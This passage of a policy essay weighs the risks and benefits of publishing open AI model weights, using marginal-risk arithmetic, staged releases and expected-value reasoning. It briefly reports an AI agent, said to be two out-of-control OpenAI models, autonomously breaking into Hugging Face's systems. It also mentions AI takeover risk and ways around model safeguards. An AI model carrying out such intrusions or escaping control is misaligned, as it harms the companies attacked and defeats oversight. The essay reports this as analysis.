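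The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally better than the open models, but on most tests at least one open model already matched or nearly matched the ordinary gpt-oss. On separate tests from SecureBio, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model. It did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

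Extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking, and o3 matched or beat it on every test. No model got through any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of the hardest contest problems. That might be practical for a rich attacker working on a private copy of the software, but so many attempts on a live system would probably expose the attacker.

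They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what was already available. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had judged that o3 was below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model crosses that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats.

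OpenAI had also tried to weaken the first link by filtering hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halving some of the biology data. This seems to have achieved little, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. Filtering worked better in a joint study described in AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, where it was over ten times more effective against malicious retraining than safeguards added later. Casper and colleagues suggest that the result may depend on how developers filter the data.

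Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other open models in the same way as gpt-oss. This probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, which supports OpenAI's conclusion. More seriously, the study measured differences in test scores, so it covers only the first two links and part of the fourth. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that other factors could matter, such as how easy a model is to run or retrain. A model no more capable than its rivals could still raise the third link if many more people were able to use it.

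METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of them. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for the High threshold. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. METR did not review whether releasing the model was a good idea.

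*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, criticises the decision for relying on internal rules without outside oversight. METR's review answers part of this criticism, but METR had no say in the outcome. The paper also objects that OpenAI compared its model with "a moving target", an objection that applies to every developer that compares its model with those already available.

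### The moving baseline

If developers compare each release with the one before, a series of small increases can add up to a large one. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 10% raise it 2.6 times in total, since 1.1¹⁰ is about 2.59. Suppose the chance of some disaster is 1% a year before the first release:

| Release | Yearly risk afterwards | Added since the previous release | Added since the start |
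|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.10% | 0.10 points | 0.10 points |
| 5th | 1.61% | 0.15 points | 0.61 points |
| 10th | 2.59% | 0.24 points | 1.59 points |
| 20th | 6.73% | 0.61 points | 5.73 points |

A rule that no release may raise the risk by more than 10% would allow all of these. It would also allow the twentieth release to add six times as much risk as the first, because each 10% is taken from a higher starting risk.

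Risk can also accumulate across releases even if no release makes the next one more dangerous. If twenty releases each carry an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and advise developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well as the increase. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) more bluntly calls comparison with a developer's previous open release "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". The term "slippery slope" fits these comparisons better than it fits the misuse chain, because the steps are small and similar, and each release becomes part of the baseline used to justify the next.

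One remedy is to measure every release against a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023, from comparisons with the most dangerous models already available. Developers don't consistently say which they use. In the example above, the risk after the tenth release is 1.59 points higher than in a world without modern AI, but only 0.24 points higher than with the models already available. The larger figure is how far the whole series has raised the risk, and the smaller one is what the tenth release adds.

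### Releases that add nothing

The usual reply is that a release does no extra harm if it gives attackers nothing they didn't already have. In that case the two products are equal and the added risk is zero, even after ten such releases, so the 2.6-fold rise doesn't happen. The 18% figure is also too high if the twenty models are nearly interchangeable, because it assumes their risks are independent. If all twenty offer the same dangerous help, their risks share a cause, and the total may be little more than 1%.

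This reply's arithmetic is right, but developers cannot easily tell whether a release adds nothing. Some of the tests in the gpt-oss study had margins of error of several percentage points. If a 10% rise in risk is too small for a developer's tests to detect, the developer could find "no difference" for ten releases in a row while the risk rose to 2.6 times its original level.

The answer can also depend on which test the developer chooses. According to the model card for *GLM-5.3*, which Z.ai published in August 2026, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws. A version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro had already scored 83.3%, so someone who looked only at CyberGym could have called the release redundant. But on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for its predecessor, and no other open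 model listed scored above 40%.

Even two equally capable models may not be interchangeable to an attacker. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examine companies that reserve the right to weaken their safeguards if a rival has weaker ones. They give three conditions for this to leave the risk of misuse unchanged:

- Attackers know about the rival's model.
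- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing by using the two models together.

They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. The same conditions apply to a new open-weight release. An obscure model might have had the dangerous capability for months before a famous company's release brought that capability to the attention of people who would misuse it.

A release may also only bring forward a risk that was coming anyway. In July 2026, AISI put the gap in hacking skills between closed and open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Suppose a developer knows that a rival will publish an equally capable model in five months, and the harm has a 1% chance a year. Going first then adds about 0.4 percentage points (five twelfths of 1%) to the chance of harm and gives defenders five fewer months to prepare.

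*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that counting rivals' future models in this way could lead every company to act recklessly because it expects the others to. A comment on the forum post *marginal risk is bs* shows how large the effect can be, though its example is about AI that might kill everyone, not about misuse. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building such an AI, and there is a 10% chance that the first to succeed has made it safe. The chance of disaster is then (1 − 0.2³) × 90%, or about 89%. If one developer dropped out, it would still be about 86%. Each developer can truthfully say that it adds only about three percentage points, but if all three stopped, the risk would fall by 89 points.

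The added risk of one release is the right figure for a developer that can't influence what other developers release. A government that can set a rule for all developers should instead compare the risk with all the releases to the risk with none of them.

### Zones and a staged release

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 uses both kinds of comparison. They wrote it for Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. It sorts models into three zones by the risk that remains after safety measures, taking into account what people could do to the weights after release:

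| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for versions that someone has modified maliciously | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of the effects |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures | Release in stages, or restrict access to approved users or a hosted service |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate again |

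These zones depend on the level of risk rather than the increase since the last model, so many small increases should eventually push a model out of the green zone. Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases can compound, and ask developers to review their thresholds periodically.

To judge whether a model crosses the threshold, a developer considers where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do after the worst plausible retraining, and how well society could cope. The model crosses the threshold when the first three factors together exceed what society can absorb. The same weights might therefore be acceptable once companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, but not before. Publishing the weights makes the first two factors worse, so a capability that is acceptable in a hosted model can be too dangerous in an open one.

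Under the framework, developers compare a model with others to decide how much testing it needs. Models that exceed the best closed ones need the most testing, and those well below them need only lighter checks. The baseline therefore moves again, because the best closed models keep improving. A model seven months behind them may be more capable than anything that existed a year earlier. The framework also gives no probabilities for the zones and relies on "holistic judgment", so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones.

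Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners tested it first, wider access through a hosted service followed, and Z.ai then published the weights. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI saying that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for such a delay. Since Z.ai helped write the framework, its release is not an independent test of it.

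The delay could have weakened the fifth link by giving defenders time to repair software. Z.ai said that its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. If someone repaired a flaw before the weights came out, attackers could no longer use it against updated systems. But two weeks is a short time for repairs, and the delay did nothing about flaws that nobody had found. Once the weights were public, the second, third and fourth links were much the same as if Z.ai had released the weights on the first day.

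## Do arguments for release meet the same standard?

Some arguments for release meet the same standard. People already save money with open-weight models, keep private data on their own machines and adapt models to their own languages, and each of these benefits depends on only one or two steps. Larger claims, for example that release makes AI safer or prevents tyranny, depend on nearly as many steps as the misuse forecasts, and each has at least one step with little evidence behind it.

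### Scrutiny by outsiders

In the letter that Nvidia published in July 2026, technology companies argue that open weights allow "a broad community of researchers and developers" to find vulnerabilities in models and develop safeguards. By August 2, 235 companies had signed, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. Written out, their argument has five steps:

1. Outsiders study the model in ways that a hosted service would not allow.
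2. They find a flaw that the developer missed.
3. Someone fixes it.
4. The people who run the model switch to the fixed version.
5. The fixes prevent more harm than attackers cause with the same access.

The evidence is best for the first step. Kapoor and colleagues note that researchers need the weights for several kinds of safety and security work. Companies also tend to retire their hosted models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment on them. But to find out where a model's bias came from, researchers also need its training data, which developers of open models don't usually publish.

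Whether a flaw is found depends on how many people look. If 1,000 researchers each have an independent 0.5% chance of spotting it, the chance that at least one does is 99%. But most models get far less attention. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese account of a report by the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives figures for mid-2026: 1.5% of the site's model pages accounted for 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads each.

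The fourth step is weaker. The host of a closed model can correct it for every user at once, but Tse and colleagues point out that correcting an open model works only if the people building on it adopt the fix. Developers have made more than 170,000 models from Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). When Alibaba repairs a flaw in Qwen, those models keep the flaw until their developers fix them too.

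Suppose outsiders find 80% of an open model's serious flaws, the developer fixes 70% of those, and half of users install the new version. The average user gets a fix for 28% of the flaws. If the developer of a hosted model finds only 50% of the flaws without outside help and fixes 70% of those, every user gets a fix for 35%. These figures are invented, but they show how an advantage in finding flaws can disappear when users are slow to update.

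The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, where public code has often been more secure than secret code. The comparison works for flaws that hurt a model's own users, because they have a reason to update. It fails for misuse, because someone who wants a model's help making a weapon will keep the old version.

Scrutiny can also help in fewer steps. Researchers publish what they learn and developers use it in the next model, open or closed, without users having to update anything. Amodei, writing for Anthropic, mentions joint research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that might make open weights safer. But he rejects the claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

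### The same tools for defenders

In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026) that defenders "need the same capabilities" as attackers and that open source is the fastest way to give everyone those capabilities. This argument justifies a release only if defenders can get a model as good as the attackers' and start using it in time. They must then use it to stop attacks they could not have stopped otherwise, and the harm they prevent must exceed the harm the release causes.

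Delangue was speaking from experience. In July 2026 an AI agent acting on its own broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the security team had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the team first tried hosted models, which blocked its requests because the records contained real attack commands. The team then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, where it finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days, and none of the credentials in the records left the company.

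This is good evidence that an open model can give defenders help they could not get elsewhere. It is one case, however, and the defender was a company that specialises in AI models. The analysis also came after the break-in, so it sped up the response but did not prevent the attack. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, took the case as proof that American models should refuse less. That conclusion does not require open release, since a company could relax a hosted model's refusals for vetted security teams. Those teams would still have to send sensitive records to an outside company.

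Sherman (2026) recounts in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that the attackers were two of OpenAI's own models, which had gone out of control. This somewhat strengthens the argument for open weights. Because the attackers were closed models, an open model in this case helped the defenders without having helped the attackers.

The least supported step is that defenders adopt the tools in time. Suppose 10% of attacks on companies succeed today, and that after a release 15% succeed against companies that don't use the new model for defence and 5% against those that do. The release then reduces successful attacks only if more than half of companies adopt the model. If 30% do, the success rate rises to 12%. The required share is higher if attackers can pick out the companies that haven't adopted it.

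One company's success doesn't show what that share would be. But good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks that British officials saw in autumn 2026, so many victims had not adopted defences available long before any of these models. That is a reason to doubt they would adopt a new one quickly.

### Control by a few firms or states

A third argument for release is a warning that if governments restrict the publication of weights, the restriction will grow into a licensing system for AI development, a few firms or states will end up controlling the technology, and they will abuse that power. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, made the best-known version in July 2023 in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, which begins from proposals to license the most advanced models. He argues that because nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model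 will never do harm, regulators would let the public use only a narrow hosted service. The companies with full access could then build better models faster than anyone else, and people who crave power would steal the models or seek jobs at those companies. He warns that such imbalances of power have historically led to violence and the subservience of whole societies.

The early part of this chain is a precedent slope, and two of the mechanisms Volokh describes fit the step from restricting weights to licensing. One is the need for enforcement. *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (2022), a post on his blog The Volokh Conspiracy, uses the example of marijuana. Some people who would rather keep it legal may support harsh enforcement once it is banned. Similarly, a rule against publishing certain weights is hard to enforce if anyone can train a model in private, so people who accepted the rule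 might come to accept licences for training. Howard expects a worse outcome, because he thinks controls on development could work only with surveillance of all computers.

The other mechanism is tolerance of small changes. A government could lower the threshold for needing a licence a little each year, and each change might seem too minor to fight. Volokh asks whether legislators are likely to draw the line between the largest models and the rest, so showing that they could draw a principled line there does not answer him.

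The step from licensing to control by a few requires what Volokh calls a political power slope, in which a first decision strengthens a group that then pushes for the next. One of his examples, given in The Volokh Conspiracy, is a new bureaucracy. A licensing agency's staff would have an interest in widening its remit, and licensed companies would have the money and motive to keep competitors out.

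An event in 2026 supports part of this chain. On June 12, the US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to two of its closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Forlini reports that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards on hacking. The suspension shows that a state can cut off a closed model's users at short notice, which it could not have done to people with a downloaded copy. But the department did this through export controls, without needing a licensing system, so this power belongs in the baseline.

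Two of Howard's own claims weaken his step from licensing to control by a few. He put the cost of training a powerful model at about $100 million, which he thought any of the world's 2,000 largest companies and most governments could afford. That would leave thousands of organisations with full access. He also calls attempts to control AI pointless, because people can copy weights or train models together on gaming computers. He could reply that a law would shut out honest people while criminals and giant companies found ways around it. But he says large companies have advantages even without licensing, such as Google's data, chips and data centres, so a critic of licensing can count only the extra concentration that licensing would cause.

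The last step in Howard's argument is the causal claim that control leads to abuse, which Howard supports with history in general, without counting the powerful groups that did not oppress others. Sacks has accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences in the US. Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. The DMV comparison doesn't help Sacks much, because nearly every adult American has a driving licence and licensing has not let a few companies control who drives.

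If licensing never arrives, that won't prove Howard wrong, because a persuasive warning about a slippery slope can prevent the slide it predicts, as Rizzo and Whitman point out. Fear of such a slide can also block a useful first step, and Volokh suggests that firm legal limits on later steps make people more willing to accept the first. For AI, a law requiring tests of the most capable models could guarantee an exemption for all other models. Amodei welcomes industry proposals with such an exemption, though a later legislature could repeal it.

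### Dependence on Chinese models

Another argument for release is that if American developers withhold their weights, the world will build on Chinese models, come to depend on them, and give China influence over a vital technology. The signatories of the industry letter warn that premature restrictions would "drive innovation overseas". In *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, Chow (2026) describes them as trying to avoid driving more users to Chinese AI.

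Governments have been less consistent. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a White House adviser's 2025 statement as a sign of growing support for American leadership in open-weight AI. Axios reported that by July 2026 the Trump administration had weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research.

There is strong evidence that developers will use Chinese models when these are the best on offer. South Korean developers published 1,845 models on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Of these, 49.3% were based on Chinese models and 35.9% on American ones, according to *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026). In 2023 the shares were 1.2% and 79.5%. Ma writes for the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, but the figures come from a South Korean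 think tank.

American companies have done the same with large models. In five of the first seven months of 2026, the largest original open model from an American developer had fewer than 130 billion parameters, while the largest Chinese release each month had at least 754 billion. Most American open models above 100 billion parameters in that period were adapted from Chinese ones, although some of these adaptations only converted a model to run on particular chips.

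These shifts happened without an American ban on publishing weights, so they are weaker evidence about what a ban would add. If American weights had been unavailable in South Korea and every developer who used them had switched to Chinese models, the Chinese share would have been about 85%. If those developers had split between Chinese and South Korean models in the existing proportions, it would have been 77%. A ban could have added 28 to 36 percentage points to the Chinese share there. The increase would probably have been smaller, because some developers would have kept using older American models that they could still download.

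Supporters of this argument often cite download counts, which are less useful. Chinese models account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) reports more than three billion downloads of Qwen in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. But among models of known size, those with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. A rule that covered only the largest and most capable models would leave nearly all of these downloads unaffected.

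The step from dependence to Chinese influence has the least support. China can't switch off a model that a company in Seoul has already downloaded. Chinese laboratories could stop publishing new versions or hide flaws in them, but the United States has more direct control over foreign users of its hosted models, as it showed in June. Amodei adds that he mainly fears an authoritarian government having the most powerful AI, whether or not its models are open.

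The argument assumes that Chinese models are good enough to replace American ones. If they are, an American release adds less risk, since attackers can use the Chinese models too, but it also adds less benefit for everyone else, which the argument's supporters may not want.

### Benefits that need only a step or two

The everyday benefits of open weights have much shorter chains:

| Benefit | What has to happen after release | An observed case |
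|---|---|---|
| Cheaper use | Someone runs the model for less than a comparable hosted one costs | GLM-5.2 at $4.40 per million tokens, against $50 for Claude Fable 5 |
| Privacy | An organisation runs the model on its own machines | Hugging Face's investigation of its break-in |
| Local adaptation | A developer trains the model further for a language or a job | More than 170,000 models made from Qwen |

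The prices are for output tokens, which are words or parts of words, and 凤凰网 takes them from Hugging Face's autumn report. GLM-5.2 also beat Fable 5 in a test of designing web pages. Fable 5 is better at other work, so the cheaper model saves money only on tasks it does well enough. Many tasks seem to qualify. 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* reports that open models handled nearly a third of the AI requests on Vercel, a platform for running web applications, in June 2026.

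Two steps at 95% each give a combined probability of 90%, so multiplication hardly affects these benefits. Five steps at 70% each give 17%, whether they lead to safer AI or to a pandemic. Anyone who dismisses the misuse chain because it has too many uncertain steps should equally discount the arguments for release based on scrutiny and concentrated power. Supporters of release can also use the defence that a small chance of catastrophe matters, since a small chance of tyranny may matter as much as a small chance of a pandemic.

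A benefit can be nearly certain but small. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy, and relied on comparisons such as an estimate that open-source software will eventually contribute about 2.2% of national income. The benefit of a release also depends on the baseline, because a hospital that already runs a good open model on its own machines gains little from another of the same quality.

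### When defenders of release are asked for probabilities

The industry letter contains no probabilities for either the risks or the benefits. Its signatories ask for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". If benefits also had to be real and demonstrated, cheaper use would qualify because people can show the savings, but the claim that open weights prevent more attacks than they cause would not.

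Howard writes that we "will not truly understand the impacts of advanced AI until we create it". If so, nobody can know that licensing would end in subservience either. He concludes that governments should be very careful about laws that may prove impossible to undo. Critics of release make the same argument about publishing weights. Kapoor and colleagues are more even-handed, calling both the benefits and the risks theoretical and setting out the research that would test them.

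In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander, who calls himself neutral, gives a reason to do without a forecast. He argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, so the first attack with AI's help would probably be small and governments would react at once. He admits that attacks are so rare that none might happen in between. Publicly recorded cases of people pursuing biological agents average one every two and a half years. At that rate, if AI took two years to go from doubling an attack's effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand, the chance of no case in that time would be about 45%. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent, which would lower that figure, and thinks a wave of hacking would alarm governments first. But even a prompt ban would not remove the copies people had already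 downloaded.

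## How likely must the harm be to justify withholding weights?

Even an unlikely harm can justify withholding a model's weights if it is large enough compared with the benefit of release. Suppose release would bring $10 billion in benefits but might lead to a disaster costing $1 trillion. Withholding the weights is then worthwhile if release would raise the chance of the disaster by more than one percentage point.

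### The break-even probability

A developer that withholds weights gives up the benefits of the release and avoids the harm it might have caused. On average, withholding is better when

*p* × *H* > *B*

where *p* is the added risk, *H* is the size of the harm, and *B* is the benefit people lose if the weights stay private. The break-even probability is therefore *B* ÷ *H*:

| Size of the harm | $1 billion benefit lost | $10 billion benefit lost | $100 billion benefit lost |
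|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 5% | 50% | Never worth withholding |
| $100 billion | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| $10 trillion | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

"More likely than not" is the right threshold only when the possible harm is about twice the benefit. If the harm would be much larger than that, the threshold is far too high.

Suppose a $1 trillion disaster could not happen without the release, and each of the six links in the misuse chain has a 47% chance, given the links before it. The disaster then has a 1.1% chance of happening, so anyone who predicts it will be wrong about 99 times in 100. But 1.1% is above the break-even of 1%, so the chain is still a reason for caution. Conversely, if a release is 90% certain to cause $1 billion of extra fraud but brings $10 billion in benefits, the developer should still publish.

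The benefit of releasing weights must also be measured against a baseline. If a model would be worth $50 billion with public weights and $40 billion as a hosted service, withholding the weights costs $10 billion.

Under the formula, a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion is as bad as a certain loss of $10 billion. Many people would pay extra to avoid the gamble, as homeowners do when they buy fire insurance that costs more than their average loss, so they would withhold weights at a lower probability than the formula requires. A developer may have the opposite incentive, because it can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $20 billion expects to earn $1 billion from a release. Even if a disaster would bankrupt it, publishing is profitable on average as long as the chance of disaster is below 5%, which is five times the break-even probability for society.

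### Why some slippery slopes are convincing

The psychologists Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) used similar reasoning in *The Slippery Slope Argument* to explain why some slippery slope arguments are stronger than others. They tested an account they call Bayesian because it treats probabilities as degrees of belief that people revise as they get evidence. On this account, an argument is stronger when its predicted outcome is more probable and when that outcome is worse. The account implies that avoiding an action can be rational even if the feared outcome is improbable, provided the outcome is catastrophic enough.

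They gave 60 students four short arguments each and asked them to rate how convincing each was, from 0 to 10. One argument opposed legalising voluntary euthanasia. In some versions the predicted outcome was "medical murder", and in others hospital patients would feel their lives were less worthwhile. Some versions also gave a reason to expect the outcome, such as the difficulty of writing clear guidelines for doctors, and others gave a reason to doubt it. Students found the arguments more convincing when the outcome was likelier and when it was worse.

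*The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation* (Corner, 2008) reports three repetitions with similar results. In one, 76 students rated arguments with likely outcomes 5.8 on average and those with unlikely outcomes 4.4. They rated arguments with very bad outcomes 5.8 on average and those with milder outcomes 4.5. Among 80 other students, support for voluntary identity cards fell by 1.25 points on a 0-to-10 scale after a strong argument against them and by 0.25 points after a weak one.

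However, people did not clearly multiply probability by severity. Raising a probability from 10% to 20% adds $1 billion to the expected harm of a $10 billion disaster and $100 billion to that of a $1 trillion disaster, so probability should matter more when the outcome is worse. Corner found no such pattern in the pooled data from all 313 participants. The two factors did interact in one of the four experiments, but probability mattered less for the worse outcomes.

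People may still be reasoning well. If their ratings follow the logarithm of the expected harm, as loudness ratings roughly follow the logarithm of a sound's intensity, the two factors should add. But a rating of 6 instead of 5 could then reflect a tenfold difference in expected harm, so how convincing an argument feels is a poor guide to whether the harm exceeds the benefit.

Corner also found that people rated the same bad outcome as slightly less bad when avoiding it required a big sacrifice. He suggests that playing down the harm may relieve the discomfort of not wanting to make the sacrifice. If developers do the same, those with the most to lose by withholding a model will tend to underestimate *H*, which is a reason to have someone else estimate it.

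The psychologists' later work concerns precedent slopes. In *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011), they report that a slope argument is stronger when its first and last steps are similar, because people are then more likely to put both in the same category. In one of their earlier experiments, students had to decide whether a place in Finland with 179 species of large animals deserved protection from development. When the government had just protected a place with 194 species, 11 of 15 students said yes. When the protected place had 218 species, none of 15 did. Students also found a slippery slope argument about the two places more convincing when the numbers of species were closer (an average rating of 4.0 compared with 2.6).

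This supports the worry that licensing rules could spread to smaller AI models, but it has little bearing on the misuse chain, because that chain is causal.

### Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, weighed the expected harms and benefits of open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimated that publishing such models would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than if only well-protected closed models had this ability.

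Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which Greenblatt says killed around 30 million people. He thinks open weights would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". An increase of exactly 0.1 percentage points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the increase would have to be about 0.33 points, or some pandemics would have to be much worse than COVID-19. He does expect a few extreme cases to account for much of the average.

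He values each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Publishing the weights instead of hosting the model would have to add roughly 0.1% to 1% to the economy to match that, and he doubts it would. On these figures alone, a developer should withhold the weights.

Greenblatt nevertheless thinks such releases probably do more good than harm, because they could reduce the much larger danger of AI systems taking control from humanity. He puts the chance of that at roughly 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of people on average. Open weights could help by letting outside researchers study and retrain capable models, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do.

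Twenty per cent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths. To offset 100,000 deaths, a year of open release would have to reduce that total by only one part in 16,000. But if it increased the total by the same fraction, the expected deaths from release would double. Greenblatt accepts that open weights could increase the danger in some ways, for example by helping outsiders make AI more capable. He judges that the reduction is larger but does not estimate its size, so the benefit is the weakest part of his argument.

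He would not campaign for these releases, which he calls "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, but he also thinks people who mainly fear an AI takeover should not campaign against them. He expects open weights to become harmful on balance once models can greatly speed up AI research or survive and copy themselves without human help. His argument would also be weaker if safety researchers had better access to closed models, because that would provide much of the same benefit.

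Readers criticised both sides of Greenblatt's calculation. One said that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's large V3 and R1 models, and mostly worked with models of 8 or 32 billion parameters. If so, publishing only small models would preserve most of the research benefit. Greenblatt replied that he was quite uncertain, and that large models should become more useful to researchers as the tools for running them improve.

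One reader thought the 0.1% figure for the harm was too low. Another doubted that terrorists try to maximise damage, since they rarely use the destructive methods already available to them. Greenblatt agreed that there are few potential bioterrorists, but argued that a small number of slightly competent attempts would justify a probability this low. A third reader calculated that epidemics have killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year since 1900. That would be about 2.4 million people a year today, so 100,000 more deaths would be an increase of about 4%. He did not know whether that was too high or too low.

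### Tiny probabilities of vast harms

Greenblatt's case for release can depend on a change of one part in 16,000 because the danger he weighs is so large. Critics of release can use the same method. Suppose a critic says a release has a one in a million chance of killing everyone. At $10 million a life, the harm is $80 quadrillion, and the break-even probability for a $10 billion benefit is one in eight million. The critic's estimate is high enough to rule out the release, but nobody could check it. If the critic also counts the future generations who would never be born, the break-even probability falls much further, and almost any action becomes too dangerous.

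Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and threatens to harm an enormous number of people if you refuse. However little you believe him, he can name a number large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet.

One way to resist is to require evidence for the size of the whole product to within a factor of about ten. The stranger fails this test because no evidence distinguishes a one in a trillion chance that he is telling the truth from a chance a trillion times smaller.

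The misuse chain does only slightly better. Suppose its six links multiply to 1%, and each estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is uncertain by a factor of about 5.5 (2 to the power √6), which gives a range from about 0.2% to 5.5%. If all the errors are in the same direction, the total could be wrong by a factor of 64. Even the range from 0.2% to 5.5% is too wide to settle a decision with a break-even of 1%, but it is enough for one with a break-even of 0.01%, because the whole range is well above that. Righetti's range for the yearly risk with a capable AI is wider, from 0.15% to 13%.

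A fair comparison must also include chains of events that lead from withholding the weights to disaster. Defenders without a good model might fail to stop a devastating cyberattack, or a small group with the only powerful AI might seize control. If the chance that everyone dies is one in a million either way, the two risks cancel. If it is three in a million with release and one in a million without, release adds 16,000 expected deaths. But nobody has the evidence to distinguish three in a million from one in a million, so neither side should rely on the difference.

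These requirements don't justify ignoring every small probability. Nuclear regulators commonly aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below about one in 10,000 a year, and engineers can support such figures with records of pump and valve failures. A probability of 1%, or even 0.1%, is not tiny by this standard.

Requiring evidence is risky, since the most convincing evidence may be the disaster itself. It is therefore worth asking whether a developer can get the evidence before publishing the weights, and what people would lose because of the delay.

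### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

A developer can publish withheld weights later but can't recall published ones. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a similar choice in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A landowner who preserves a wilderness this year can still develop it next year, but one who develops it now can't undo the development. When people may learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it for now has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines this as the gain in expected benefits from being able to wait and learn, compared with the better of the two choices available today.

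Suppose publishing a model now would bring $4 billion in benefits over the next year and $6 billion after that. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance the model gives attackers real help. If it does, publishing it creates an 8% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected harm of $80 billion. Otherwise, publishing is harmless. A year of testing would settle whether the model gives attackers real help.

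| Choice | Harmless model (90% chance) | Dangerous model (10% chance) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | +$10 billion | −$70 billion | +$2 billion |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test for a year, then decide | +$6 billion | 0 | +$5.4 billion |

The overall chance of disaster is 0.8%, below the break-even of 1%, so a developer that had to choose today should publish. But testing first is worth $3.4 billion more than publishing now, even after subtracting the first year's lost benefits. This difference is called the quasi-option value. Withholding weights for a year can therefore be justified even when the risk is too small to justify withholding them forever.

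Delay is worthwhile only if the developer learns enough from it and it doesn't cost too much. In this example, the test has to catch at least 54% of dangerous models. If it caught only half, waiting would be worth $1.7 billion on average, less than publishing immediately. With a perfect test, waiting is better if the delay costs less than about $7.8 billion of the $10 billion.

Offering the model as a hosted service can reduce the cost of delay. If the developer did this with good safeguards during the year of testing, and users got $3 billion of the first year's $4 billion in benefits, waiting would be worth $8.4 billion.

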